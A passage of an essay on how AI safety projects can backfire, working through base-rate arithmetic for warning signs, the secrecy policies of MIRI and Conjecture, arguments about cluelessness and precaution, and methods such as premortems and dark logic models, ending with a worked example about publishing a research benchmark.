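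The cases are also on the list because critics think they went wrong. Ord acknowledges a similar problem with his list of people who influenced the atomic bomb, which favors those whose actions were easy to observe and turned out to matter. Nobody has compiled a comparable list of AI safety projects that showed the same warning signs but did no harm.

That missing list matters more than any detail in the table. Suppose that one safety project in ten does more harm than good, and that every harmful one draws attention to AGI. If 80% of the good projects do so too, the chance that an attention-drawing project is harmful is:

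0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12%

The sign barely raises the estimate above 10%. If only 20% of the good projects draw attention to AGI, the estimate rises to 36%. The harmful projects look the same in both calculations, so no one can tell which estimate is closer to the truth by studying those projects more closely.

Warnings go through a similar filter. If 100 critics each make a prediction that has a 5% chance of looking right by luck, about five will look right, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. People quote those five for years and forget the others. A warning that names several possible outcomes is even more likely to look right by luck. People remember Hoffman for warning of a race, although he thought it more likely that OpenAI would be a distraction.

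## How many good projects would these warning signs stop?

Suppose that 100 AI safety projects are looking for money, and that 10 of them would do more harm than good. A warning sign appears on 80% of the harmful projects and on 40% of the sound ones. A funder who checks for the sign will flag:

harmful projects = 0.8 × 10 = 8

sound projects = 0.4 × 90 = 36

Only 8 of the 44 flagged projects, about 18%, would do net harm, so a funder who rejected every flagged project would lose 36 sound ones. The sign is still informative, because a flagged project is almost twice as likely to be harmful as an average one, and only 2 of the 56 unflagged projects are harmful.

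The figure is low because sound projects outnumber harmful ones nine to one. Someone who shares Karnofsky's view that a project's long-run odds are close to even would start from 50 harmful projects in 100, and two out of three projects with the same sign would then be harmful. So people who agree about what a sign means can still disagree about how to treat a project that has it.

### Requiring two signs

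A funder could flag only projects that have two signs. Suppose each sign appears in 80% of harmful projects and 40% of sound ones, and that within each group, having one sign doesn't make a project more or less likely to have the other. Then 64% of harmful projects (0.8 × 0.8) and 16% of sound ones (0.4 × 0.4) would have both.

In practice, signs often come together. A new AI company that promises to be careful depends on somebody controlling it later, and it also needs revenue, which can change its incentives. If p is the share of projects with each sign and the correlation between the signs is 0.5, the share with both is:

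p² + 0.5 × p × (1 − p)

This gives 72% of harmful projects and 28% of sound ones. For 1,000 projects, of which 100 are harmful:

| Rule for flagging a project | Harmful projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Share of flagged projects that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| Two independent signs | 64 | 144 | 31% |
| Two signs with a correlation of 0.5 | 72 | 252 | 22% |
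| Two signs that always appear together | 80 | 360 | 18% |

Even with two independent signs, more than two thirds of the flagged projects are sound, and 36 of the 100 harmful ones escape.

Flagging every project that has at least one of the five signs works much worse. If each sign appears independently on 40% of sound projects, this rule flags 92% of sound projects (1 − 0.6^5). This may be why every past case in the historical table had at least one sign.

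All these percentages are invented for illustration.

### Inquiry or veto?

A flag can lead to a rejection or just to a closer look. Let a sound project be worth 1 on average, and let a harmful one cost H. Rejecting all 44 flagged projects in the first example changes the total by:

veto = 8H − 36

Suppose instead that a review costs 0.1 per project, stops 6 of the 8 harmful projects, and wrongly stops 10% of the sound ones:

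review = 6H − 3.6 − 4.4 = 6H − 8

The review is worthwhile if a harmful project does more than 1.3 times as much harm as a sound one does good. A veto is better than the review only if the harm is more than 14 times the good. Publishing instructions for making a contagious pathogen could easily exceed that threshold, but most research papers and grants probably wouldn't. A review can also save a project that a veto would stop, by leading to changes such as leaving one dangerous detail out of a paper.

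### MIRI's private research

MIRI came close to using a warning sign as a veto. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, executive director Nate Soares announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". They would stay internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI's researchers were trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. Soares thought this might be dangerous because he couldn't tell whether their ideas would turn out to be like interval arithmetic or like probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It makes errors easier to control but never makes a computer faster, so ideas like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognize a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery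 of machine learning. Soares thought it might take years to find out which of the two MIRI's ideas resembled.

He also expected privacy to help the research. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas that might advance capabilities, and they reported thinking more freely in closed retreats. Soares listed likely drawbacks too, including harder recruiting, less outside feedback and less money from donors who couldn't see the work. He wrote that "we expect these costs to be substantial", but predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

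Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the private research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He didn't mention secrecy as a possible cause, and it's unknown whether the work would have gone better in public. MIRI had less trouble with donors than he had feared, raising more than $6 million that year, about two thirds of it from Open Philanthropy.

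Thomas Kwa worked on a later alignment project with Soares that ended in 2023. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, he says the team worried about spreading a way of thinking common to Soares and Yudkowsky. They feared it might reach OpenAI through other alignment researchers and speed up capabilities there. Kwa decided afterwards that the team hadn't had enough evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

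He gave some very rough numbers. There was perhaps a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful for capabilities. If it was, it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful and a 50% chance if they talked to many people:

careful = 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 2%

talking freely = 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 7.5%

Talking freely therefore added about 5 percentage points of risk, so the caution made sense only if such a leak would do roughly 20 times as much harm as free discussion would do good. Kwa had once put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which would have justified the caution if the harm were only six or seven times the good.

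Soares replied that he had never been confident that any of his ideas would speed up AI, only that some might, and that most ideas don't work. Another participant had heard that MIRI's confidentiality rules were "fairly paralyzing for some people in important ways". In *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a critic suggested that secrecy could work if the best researchers joined one organization that was open internally and closed to everyone else, but thought MIRI had failed to become that organization.

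### Conjecture's policy on hazardous information

Conjecture, an alignment startup in London, adopted stricter written rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covers information that could bring AGI sooner. Staff label every project secret, private or public. New technical work that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret, and anyone, including senior managers, who deliberately leaks it loses their job.

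The warning sign about secrecy is strict because large groups struggle to keep secrets. If 30 people know a secret and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is only 21% (0.95^30). Even at 99% each, it is 74%.

The policy also makes it hard to correct excessive caution. A private project's results become public only if every member agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves, so one member's mistaken objection can keep a harmless result private. One reader pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. Another worried that researchers would lose months waiting for the coordinator to approve changes.

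Conjecture published its rules partly so that others would copy them. By November 2022, according to Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), no other organization had publicly committed to a similar policy, and Conjecture knew of only one that had adopted such a policy privately. Companies kept releasing more capable models "with no signs of slowing down". Conjecture decided to publish unpolished work faster to get more criticism, but kept its restrictions on hazardous information.

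Anonymous critics objected in 2023 that only Conjecture's chief executive could see every project, so other employees might not be able to tell whether the company was adding to the danger. The critics also found its new research plan hard to judge because Conjecture withheld the details, and they suggested showing them to a few trusted researchers. Secrecy can therefore prevent the inquiry that a warning sign should lead to.

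*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a 2023 essay, argues that withholding alignment work out of such caution does far more harm than good. Unlike a government ban, which slows everyone down, it slows only the people who are worried, and the companies building the most powerful systems don't see the alignment research they need. The essay adds that nobody can work out how to build a safe general intelligence without learning something about how to build one, so people who avoid every idea that could advance capabilities will also avoid the most promising safety ideas.

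One commenter defended withholding ideas in particular cases. If an idea is true and AI developers are bound to discover it anyway, a safety researcher can keep quiet until someone else publishes it, then discuss it openly. The commenter does this often, finds the decisions "super annoying and stressful", and never learns whether they were right, but still prefers deciding case by case to following a blanket rule. Deciding case by case seems better, though withholding an idea delays any safety work that other people could have built on it.

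### Can anyone weigh the good against the harm?

The calculations so far assume that a funder can estimate how likely a project is to do harm. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes situations in which this may be impossible.

She begins with an easier case, in which someone stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes who meets whom that day, and eventually which children are born. One of their descendants could be a murderous dictator, but it is equally plausible that the dictator would be born because nobody stopped to help. A person with no reason to favor either possibility can give them equal probability, so they cancel in expectation, even though the actual consequences will almost certainly not balance out.

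What Greaves calls complex cluelessness arises under three conditions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one action tend to be substantially better than those of another.
2. There are also some reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is giving away bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators mostly count the young children whose lives the nets save. Saving them also changes the size of the population, because they may have children of their own and parents may have fewer babies when more survive. There are serious arguments that a larger population is good and serious arguments that it is bad, and they are too different in kind to cancel out as the stories about the dictator do.

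Anthony DiGiovanni, who compiled *Quotes*, makes a similar argument about AI safety. He doubts that anyone can weigh an intervention's benefits against its possible backfires precisely enough to judge it positive or negative in expectation "without making an arbitrary call". There may also be benefits and harms that nobody has thought of.

Suppose a project gains 1 if it goes well and loses 2 if it backfires, and let p be the chance that it backfires:

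expected value = (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p

The project is worth doing if p is below one third. If the evidence is compatible with any p from 10% to 50%, the expected value could be anywhere from +0.7 to −0.5. A funder who estimates p at 30% will approve the project, while one who estimates it at 35% will reject it.

The sign in the first example doesn't settle this, because it is only twice as common on harmful projects as on sound ones. Finding it doubles the odds of harm, which raises the range for the probability of harm to 18–67%, and that still includes one third. A sign would have to be more than 4.5 times as common on harmful projects as on sound ones to push the whole range above one third.

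Greaves considers several rules for someone who has a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A liberal rule forbids an action only if an alternative is better at every probability in the range, so it allows the funder to approve or reject the project. A restrictive rule forbids an action if an alternative is better at any probability in the range, which rules out both choices. She also says the ordinary approach, in which people settle on their own best estimates and act on them, may turn out to be right.

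### Replies

A contributor to *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, an online discussion of related work, objected that the same reasoning would undermine ordinary selfish decisions, yet he still wouldn't walk into the road outside his hotel without looking. Another contributor was unconvinced. People have plenty of evidence about what happens to pedestrians who don't look, but very little about how AI safety projects affect the long-run future.

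Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to a similar worry by imagining two equally skilled teams with an hour to prepare for an unfamiliar board game. One studies the rules and plans its moves, while the other throws the rules away and watches television. The first team has no feedback and may be fooling itself, but Byrnes would still bet on it. He thought much safety research is likewise far better than not thinking about the danger in advance.

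His example leaves out the kind of backfire discussed in earlier sections. Studying the rules helps only the team that does it, whereas rivals can use published safety research to build more powerful AI. Byrnes's opponent accepted that private research mostly seems harmless, apart from the time it takes, but was unsure about publishing. Both agreed that some publications are safe on any reasonable view and that others are ambiguous, but they disagreed about how common each kind was. Byrnes thought most technical safety work was safe, while his opponent thought nearly all of it was ambiguous.

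Byrnes was also willing to stop a project if its possible harm was as clear, specific and strong as its benefit. He objected to giving up a project with a clear benefit only because nobody could be sure what else it might do.

In 2021, someone asked Paul Christiano to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world. He listed several ways this could have happened, including crowding out better researchers, making irresponsible companies look respectable, and speeding up dangerous AI. But he thought that people making a serious effort to do good should usually worry much more about having no effect than about doing harm, because changing the world takes a lot of work even when you're trying, so it's hard to do by accident.

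He accepted that about half of well-intentioned actions probably make the world worse in hindsight, for the same unpredictable reasons as in Greaves's example of the old lady. He also made exceptions for attempts to gain political power and for research on dangerous pathogens, where doing harm is easier than doing good. He argued that he would be a small part of the effort to speed up AI even if he worked on it full-time, but was a much larger part of alignment research.

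One person replied that if safety researchers understand something about AI that the rest of the field has missed, a few of them could speed up AI as much as a far larger group could. RLHF is some evidence for this, although Habryka and Christiano disagree about how much it sped up AI.

If he is right, false positives may also do less harm. If three quarters of the 36 sound projects flagged in the first example would have achieved nothing, vetoing all 36 would lose only nine useful ones. Those nine might be very valuable, in which case a funder would need to know which ones they were.

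### Does doing nothing avoid the problem?

A cautious person may feel that declining to act is at least safe. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen challenge this in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021). Many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent an equal harm. But even driving to a shop changes the traffic, and through it who has accidents and who is born, for generations. Suppose an action is equally likely to cause 100 deaths or prevent 100, and deaths a person causes count double:

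(0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 2 × 100) = −50

By this reasoning, people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen don't recommend that, and think the most promising response to their argument is to accept a demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long term. The argument doesn't apply to anyone who thinks failing to prevent harm is as bad as causing it. It also concerns only harms that nobody can foresee, so it doesn't justify ignoring a specific danger. But someone who rejects an AI safety project because of vague possible side effects should explain why the same standard doesn't also rule out ordinary activities like leaving the house.

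Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, governments should prevent an activity that might be dangerous until somebody proves it safe. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a related problem: this rule forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. Stopping nuclear power can mean burning more coal, and testing a new drug for longer can leave patients without treatment. Sunstein argued that people think the principle gives clear guidance only because they notice some of the risks and overlook others.

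The same is true of a rule against any safety project that might increase the danger from AI. A funder who rejects research on detecting deceptive models avoids the risk that the research will reassure companies too much, but accepts the risk that a deceptive model goes unnoticed. In his later work, Sunstein supported special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That doesn't settle whether to fund this research, because both funding it and rejecting it could contribute to a catastrophe.

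In a 2006 paper on human enhancement, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a "reversal test" for status quo bias. Someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad considers whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they think it would, they should explain why the present amount is about right. If they can't, they may just prefer things as they are.

Someone who thinks that doubling the number of interpretability researchers would do more harm than good should say whether halving it would help. The present number depends largely on what a few donors and companies chose to fund, so it is unlikely to be ideal. There may be good reasons to oppose both changes, such as the disruption a change would cause or grounds for expecting diminishing returns. A person can also pass this test and still be wrong. Stephen Casper passes it because he would halt research on aligning superhuman systems.

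The reversal test works best for quantities people can raise or lower, such as budgets and staff numbers. It is much less useful for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, since that step has no opposite.

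## Which methods can reveal a likely backfire before anyone acts?

A funder who flags a risky project still has to work out how it might do harm. Most methods for doing this come from business and public health, and researchers have tested only a few of them.

### Premortems

Doctors perform a postmortem to learn why a patient died. In a premortem, a team pretends that its own project has already died and explains why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described the procedure:

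1. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
3. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they keep going around until the list is complete.
4. The project manager later goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

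Pretending that a plan has already failed lets people criticize it without seeming disloyal. Klein describes a premortem for software that would help the military plan air campaigns. A team member who had sat silently through the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

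A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who imagined that it might happen. According to *The premortem*, an online review of the research, the first group gave about 30% more reasons for the event. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could all have been wrong. But Klein cited the study as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

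A 2016 experiment with 101 experienced program managers and engineers provides better evidence. Teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project that had run into trouble nobody predicted, so a panel of experts could check which teams had found the real problems. Teams that held a premortem found them more often than teams that brainstormed. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, describes a similar result with 111 auditors looking for signs of fraud. Those who used premortems identified more risks, and better ones. In another study, of 52 army cadets on field exercises, teams that held premortems committed fewer fouls than teams that used the standard military review, and took no longer to plan.

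Premortems also reduce overconfidence. When 178 students assessed a plan for a flu outbreak, a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. But once the students had thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group, which is dangerous unless the solutions are good. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also found that premortems lowered confidence. Its second experiment, with 43 students, found no clear difference between doing the exercise alone and doing it in a group. A lone researcher can therefore probably benefit from a premortem, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

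Whether premortems change what people do is less clear. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made them less overconfident but more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck, and no more likely to act to improve their results. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, which listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their games. An AI company could likewise list "a competitor released first" as a reason for failure and leave its plan unchanged.

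### Imagining harm instead of failure

An ordinary premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why, will miss many backfires because the team will mostly explain why the project did no good. Critics of RLHF, for example, object to what happened after it worked. To find a backfire, the leader should ask the team to imagine that the project achieved all its goals and made the world worse as a result.

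Paul Christiano was answering a question like this in 2021 when he listed ways his research might have proved harmful. Looking back from an imagined point 100 years later, he gave five possibilities, roughly from most to least plausible:

1. He had crowded out people who would have done better alignment research, or made the field look confused or already under control.
2. He had persuaded people of conclusions that turned out to be wrong.
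3. He had given irresponsible projects social cover, which made it harder for the world to block them.
4. He had made people less worried about alignment, so they invested less in it.
5. His alignment techniques had brought dangerous AI sooner, because developers needed them or because they made AI more profitable.

He thought the second possibility was pretty likely in some important cases. If he is 80% sure of something and convinces others of it, there is a 20% chance that he has misled them. If he does this on ten unrelated questions, the chance that he misleads them at least once is 89% (1 − 0.8^10).

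The fifth possibility is close to what Oliver Habryka said about RLHF in 2023, so Christiano had identified the mechanism before ChatGPT came out. But he ranked it last, and the original RLHF research was already four years old. A premortem can produce the right answer without showing which one it is, so a team should keep an unlikely answer on its list if the harm would be large or the answer is easy to check.

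### Dark logic models

People who design public health programs often draw a logic model, a diagram that links each activity to the benefits they expect. *'Dark logic'* (Bonell, Jamal and colleagues, 2014) proposes drawing a second diagram that shows how the same activities could cause harm. Chris Bonell had led the evaluation of a youth-work program that was meant to reduce teenage pregnancy but appeared to increase it.

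The team looks for harmful pathways in three ways. It considers how participants' choices might interact with their surroundings, such as their schools and friendships. It compares the program with similar ones elsewhere, looking for harmful mechanisms they share and for reasons one did harm and another didn't. And it asks local people how the program could go wrong.

A dark logic model for the youth program might look like this:

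program selects teenagers at high risk → they spend time together → they become friends → they adopt one another's habits → more of them become pregnant

An evaluator can check each step before any pregnancies occur, for example by asking participants after two months who they spend their evenings with. If nobody has made friends through the program, this pathway is probably wrong.

Bonell and colleagues applied their method to the youth program after the harm had appeared, when it was much easier to know what to look for. Others have since used it in advance. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the protocol for a trial of volunteer "alcohol health champions", lists possible harms by category and examines each using one of Bonell's three approaches. *Hospital at home (virtual wards)* uses a dark logic model to find unanswered questions about treating patients at home instead of in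 a hospital. *Development of an overarching framework for anticipating and assessing adverse and other unintended consequences* (Stratil, Biallas and colleagues, 2024) offers a general framework for the same purpose. These uses show that the method is practical, but not that it predicts harms better than an ordinary discussion.

### Similar projects and outside critics

In reference class forecasting, a team starts from the record of similar projects instead of from its own plan. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a textbook that he and his colleagues in Israel all expected to finish in about two years, but that took eight. One of the colleagues, an expert on school curricula, had also estimated about two years before he recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

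The method works best for delays and costs, which people record. Nobody records how often AI safety projects backfire, so a funder has to assemble a small class of comparable projects and may choose it badly. The OpenAI grant could count as support for safety research or as an investment in a technology startup, and those two kinds of funding have very different track records. A small class is also weak evidence. Even if ten comparable projects did no harm, the funder couldn't rule out a true rate of harm of 26%, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of ten harmless projects in a row (0.74^10).

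An independent red team is a group of people who didn't design the plan and who try to show that it will do harm. They need to see the whole plan, and their pay shouldn't depend on their verdict. It also helps if they really disagree with the plan. In experiments around 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than someone assigned to play devil's advocate. Ben Hoffman criticized Open Philanthropy's OpenAI grant a few weeks after it was announced. Open Philanthropy could have asked him to do so before the announcement.

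### A questionnaire for researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a sheet of 15 questions that researchers can attach to a paper. Eight concern the work's long-term effect on safety, six concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for anything else. Some require a written answer and others a tick in a box. The most useful questions for finding a backfire are these:

- What is one way in which this work speeds up general capabilities or the onset of extreme risks?
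- Does it make progress on tasks that people usually consider capabilities research?
- Does it help with general goals such as efficiency, planning, reasoning, helpfulness or following clear instructions?
- Do people with more general ability or education tend to do better at the skill it studies?
- Does it improve safety alongside, or as a result of, progress in AI capabilities or in the study of AI?

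The developers of RLHF would have had to tick the box for general goals, because they were trying to make models more helpful and better at following instructions.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. In answer to a question about how the work might speed up capabilities, they wrote that the researchers had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. That change had nothing to do with morality, and someone who read only a summary of the project would have missed it. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the effect small because other tools offered similar speedups.

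Hendrycks also co-wrote *Jiminy Cricket*, so he was judging his own work. A researcher who wants to publish has a reason to call every side effect small, so an outsider should fill in a second copy. The sheet also has no question about who paid for the research or whether anyone could undo its publication, so it covers only some of the five warning signs.

### Seven precautions

80,000 Hours ends its article on accidental harm with seven precautions for people starting a project:

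1. Drop any option that could do great harm if there is a safer one.
2. Don't pursue one goal at the expense of everything else. When British hospitals faced penalties for making patients wait more than four hours, some asked ambulances to drive more slowly.
3. Ask other informed people, and stop if a significant minority expect the project to do significant harm.
4. Learn the field first, usually for at least one to three years before leading something risky.
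5. Stay honest and cooperative, even when breaking a norm seems to serve the greater good.
6. Seek more scrutiny as the stakes rise. Successful people tend to get less of it, because others become reluctant to criticize them.
7. Avoid steps that are hard to reverse, including rapid hiring.

Most of these are good habits and don't reveal a particular backfire, but the third includes a rule that a group can apply. Suppose ten advisers judge a project independently, and three objections are enough to stop it. If each adviser has a 10% chance of wrongly calling a good project harmful, the rule stops about 7% of good projects. If each has a 50% chance of recognizing a harmful project, the rule stops about 95% of harmful ones. The results are worse if the advisers share the same assumptions. 80,000 Hours also says that if an adviser thinks a project is useless rather than harmful, that isn't much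 reason to stop it.

80,000 Hours expects that cautious people, who need this advice least, will be the most likely to take it to heart.

### A worked example: publishing a hard benchmark

Suppose an evaluation group wants to publish 300 difficult tasks that test whether AI agents can do machine learning research by themselves. It hopes to warn governments before AI can greatly speed up its own development. A leading laboratory offers $3 million, 60% of the group's yearly budget, for early access to the tasks. If the group does nothing, somebody else will probably publish a similar benchmark in about a year.

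The group starts with the five warning signs:

| Warning sign | Present? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to AGI | Slightly | Developers already want to automate research, but a public ranking may excite investors |
| Knowledge that advances capabilities | Yes | Developers can train models on tasks that a program scores automatically |
| Counting on later control | Yes | The laboratory promises not to train on the tasks, and the group can't enforce this |
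| Incentive drift | Yes | The group would need the laboratory's money again next year |
| Irreversibility | Yes | Nobody can recall the tasks once people have downloaded them |

Nearly every sign is present, but since many good projects carry several of them, this is a reason to investigate and not to cancel.

Next, the group holds a premortem with two outsiders who have no ties to the laboratory. The director announces that the benchmark became famous and that the world is worse off. Everyone writes down reasons anonymously, because some of the staff owe their salaries to the funder. The group turns the most worrying answers into a pathway, and for each link it chooses an early indicator and a response:

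| Link in the harmful pathway | Early indicator | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The group becomes dependent on the laboratory | The contract gives the laboratory the answers or restricts disclosure of the funding | Refuse the money |
| Developers train on the tasks | A model scores over 10 points higher on public tasks than on equally hard hidden ones | Stop releasing tasks |
| This makes models better at research in general | In a trial, training an open model on 50 tasks raises its score on unrelated research questions by over 3 points | Publish results but never the tasks |
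| Companies compete for the top score | Two companies advertise their scores to customers or investors | Stop ranking models in public |
| Governments don't use the warning | No government agency agrees within six months to receive the results | End the project |

The last link concerns the missing benefit, since even a small harm makes the project a mistake if nobody uses the warning.

The group can now look for the cheapest link to break. Suppose it puts the chance that developers train on published tasks at 60%, the chance that this improves their models' research ability in general at 50%, and the chance that they then use the models to speed up AI development at 40%:

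0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%

If the group publishes 20 sample tasks and keeps the other 280 private, it thinks the first figure will fall to 20%:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4%

If the tasks stay private, outside researchers can't check them for mistakes. The group could let a few researchers inspect the full set under an agreement not to share it. It could also cap the laboratory's contribution at a quarter of the group's budget and disclose the funding on the first page. FrontierMath lost some credibility because Epoch AI didn't disclose OpenAI's funding from the start.

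The training trial has to happen before publication, and it has to include enough research questions to tell a real change from chance. With 100 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by five points, so the group would need about 2,000 for a three-point threshold to be useful.

The evaluation group should also write down its thresholds before it sees any results. After a year of work, with a launch date approaching, people will find reasons why a gain of four points is acceptable. General review questions, like those Open Philanthropy set for its OpenAI grant, make it even easier to reach a convenient answer. But a group can also rewrite a precise rule, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The evaluation group could therefore publish its thresholds and let three outsiders it doesn't pay decide whether the results have crossed one.

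Dickinson proposes a "midmortem", which repeats the premortem halfway through a project. The idea draws on a 1988 study in which eight task forces changed their way of working near the midpoint and were hard to influence afterwards. The only evidence for the midmortem itself is feedback from 14 business students. Still, a second session would give the group a chance to notice changes since the first, such as a new contract with the laboratory.

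### Harms these methods are likely to miss

The exercise examines one project at a time, so it can miss harms that many projects cause together. If 30 groups each publish a small set of research tasks, each group may correctly conclude that its own set makes little difference, even though developers combine all 30 into excellent training material.

It can't reveal much about an assumption everyone taking part shares. If the staff, the outsiders and the red team all believe that the laboratory is trustworthy, nobody will write down that it isn't. People may also keep quiet about a harm they see, even in an anonymous exercise, if the group is so small that others could guess who wrote it.

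Long chains of events are even harder to foresee. People running a premortem in 2010 on Eliezer Yudkowsky's introduction of Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel could easily have suggested that DeepMind would speed up AGI. They would have been very unlikely to suggest the chain of events that led from there to the founding of OpenAI, and even if they had, it would have been one of many equally detailed stories, nearly all of them false.
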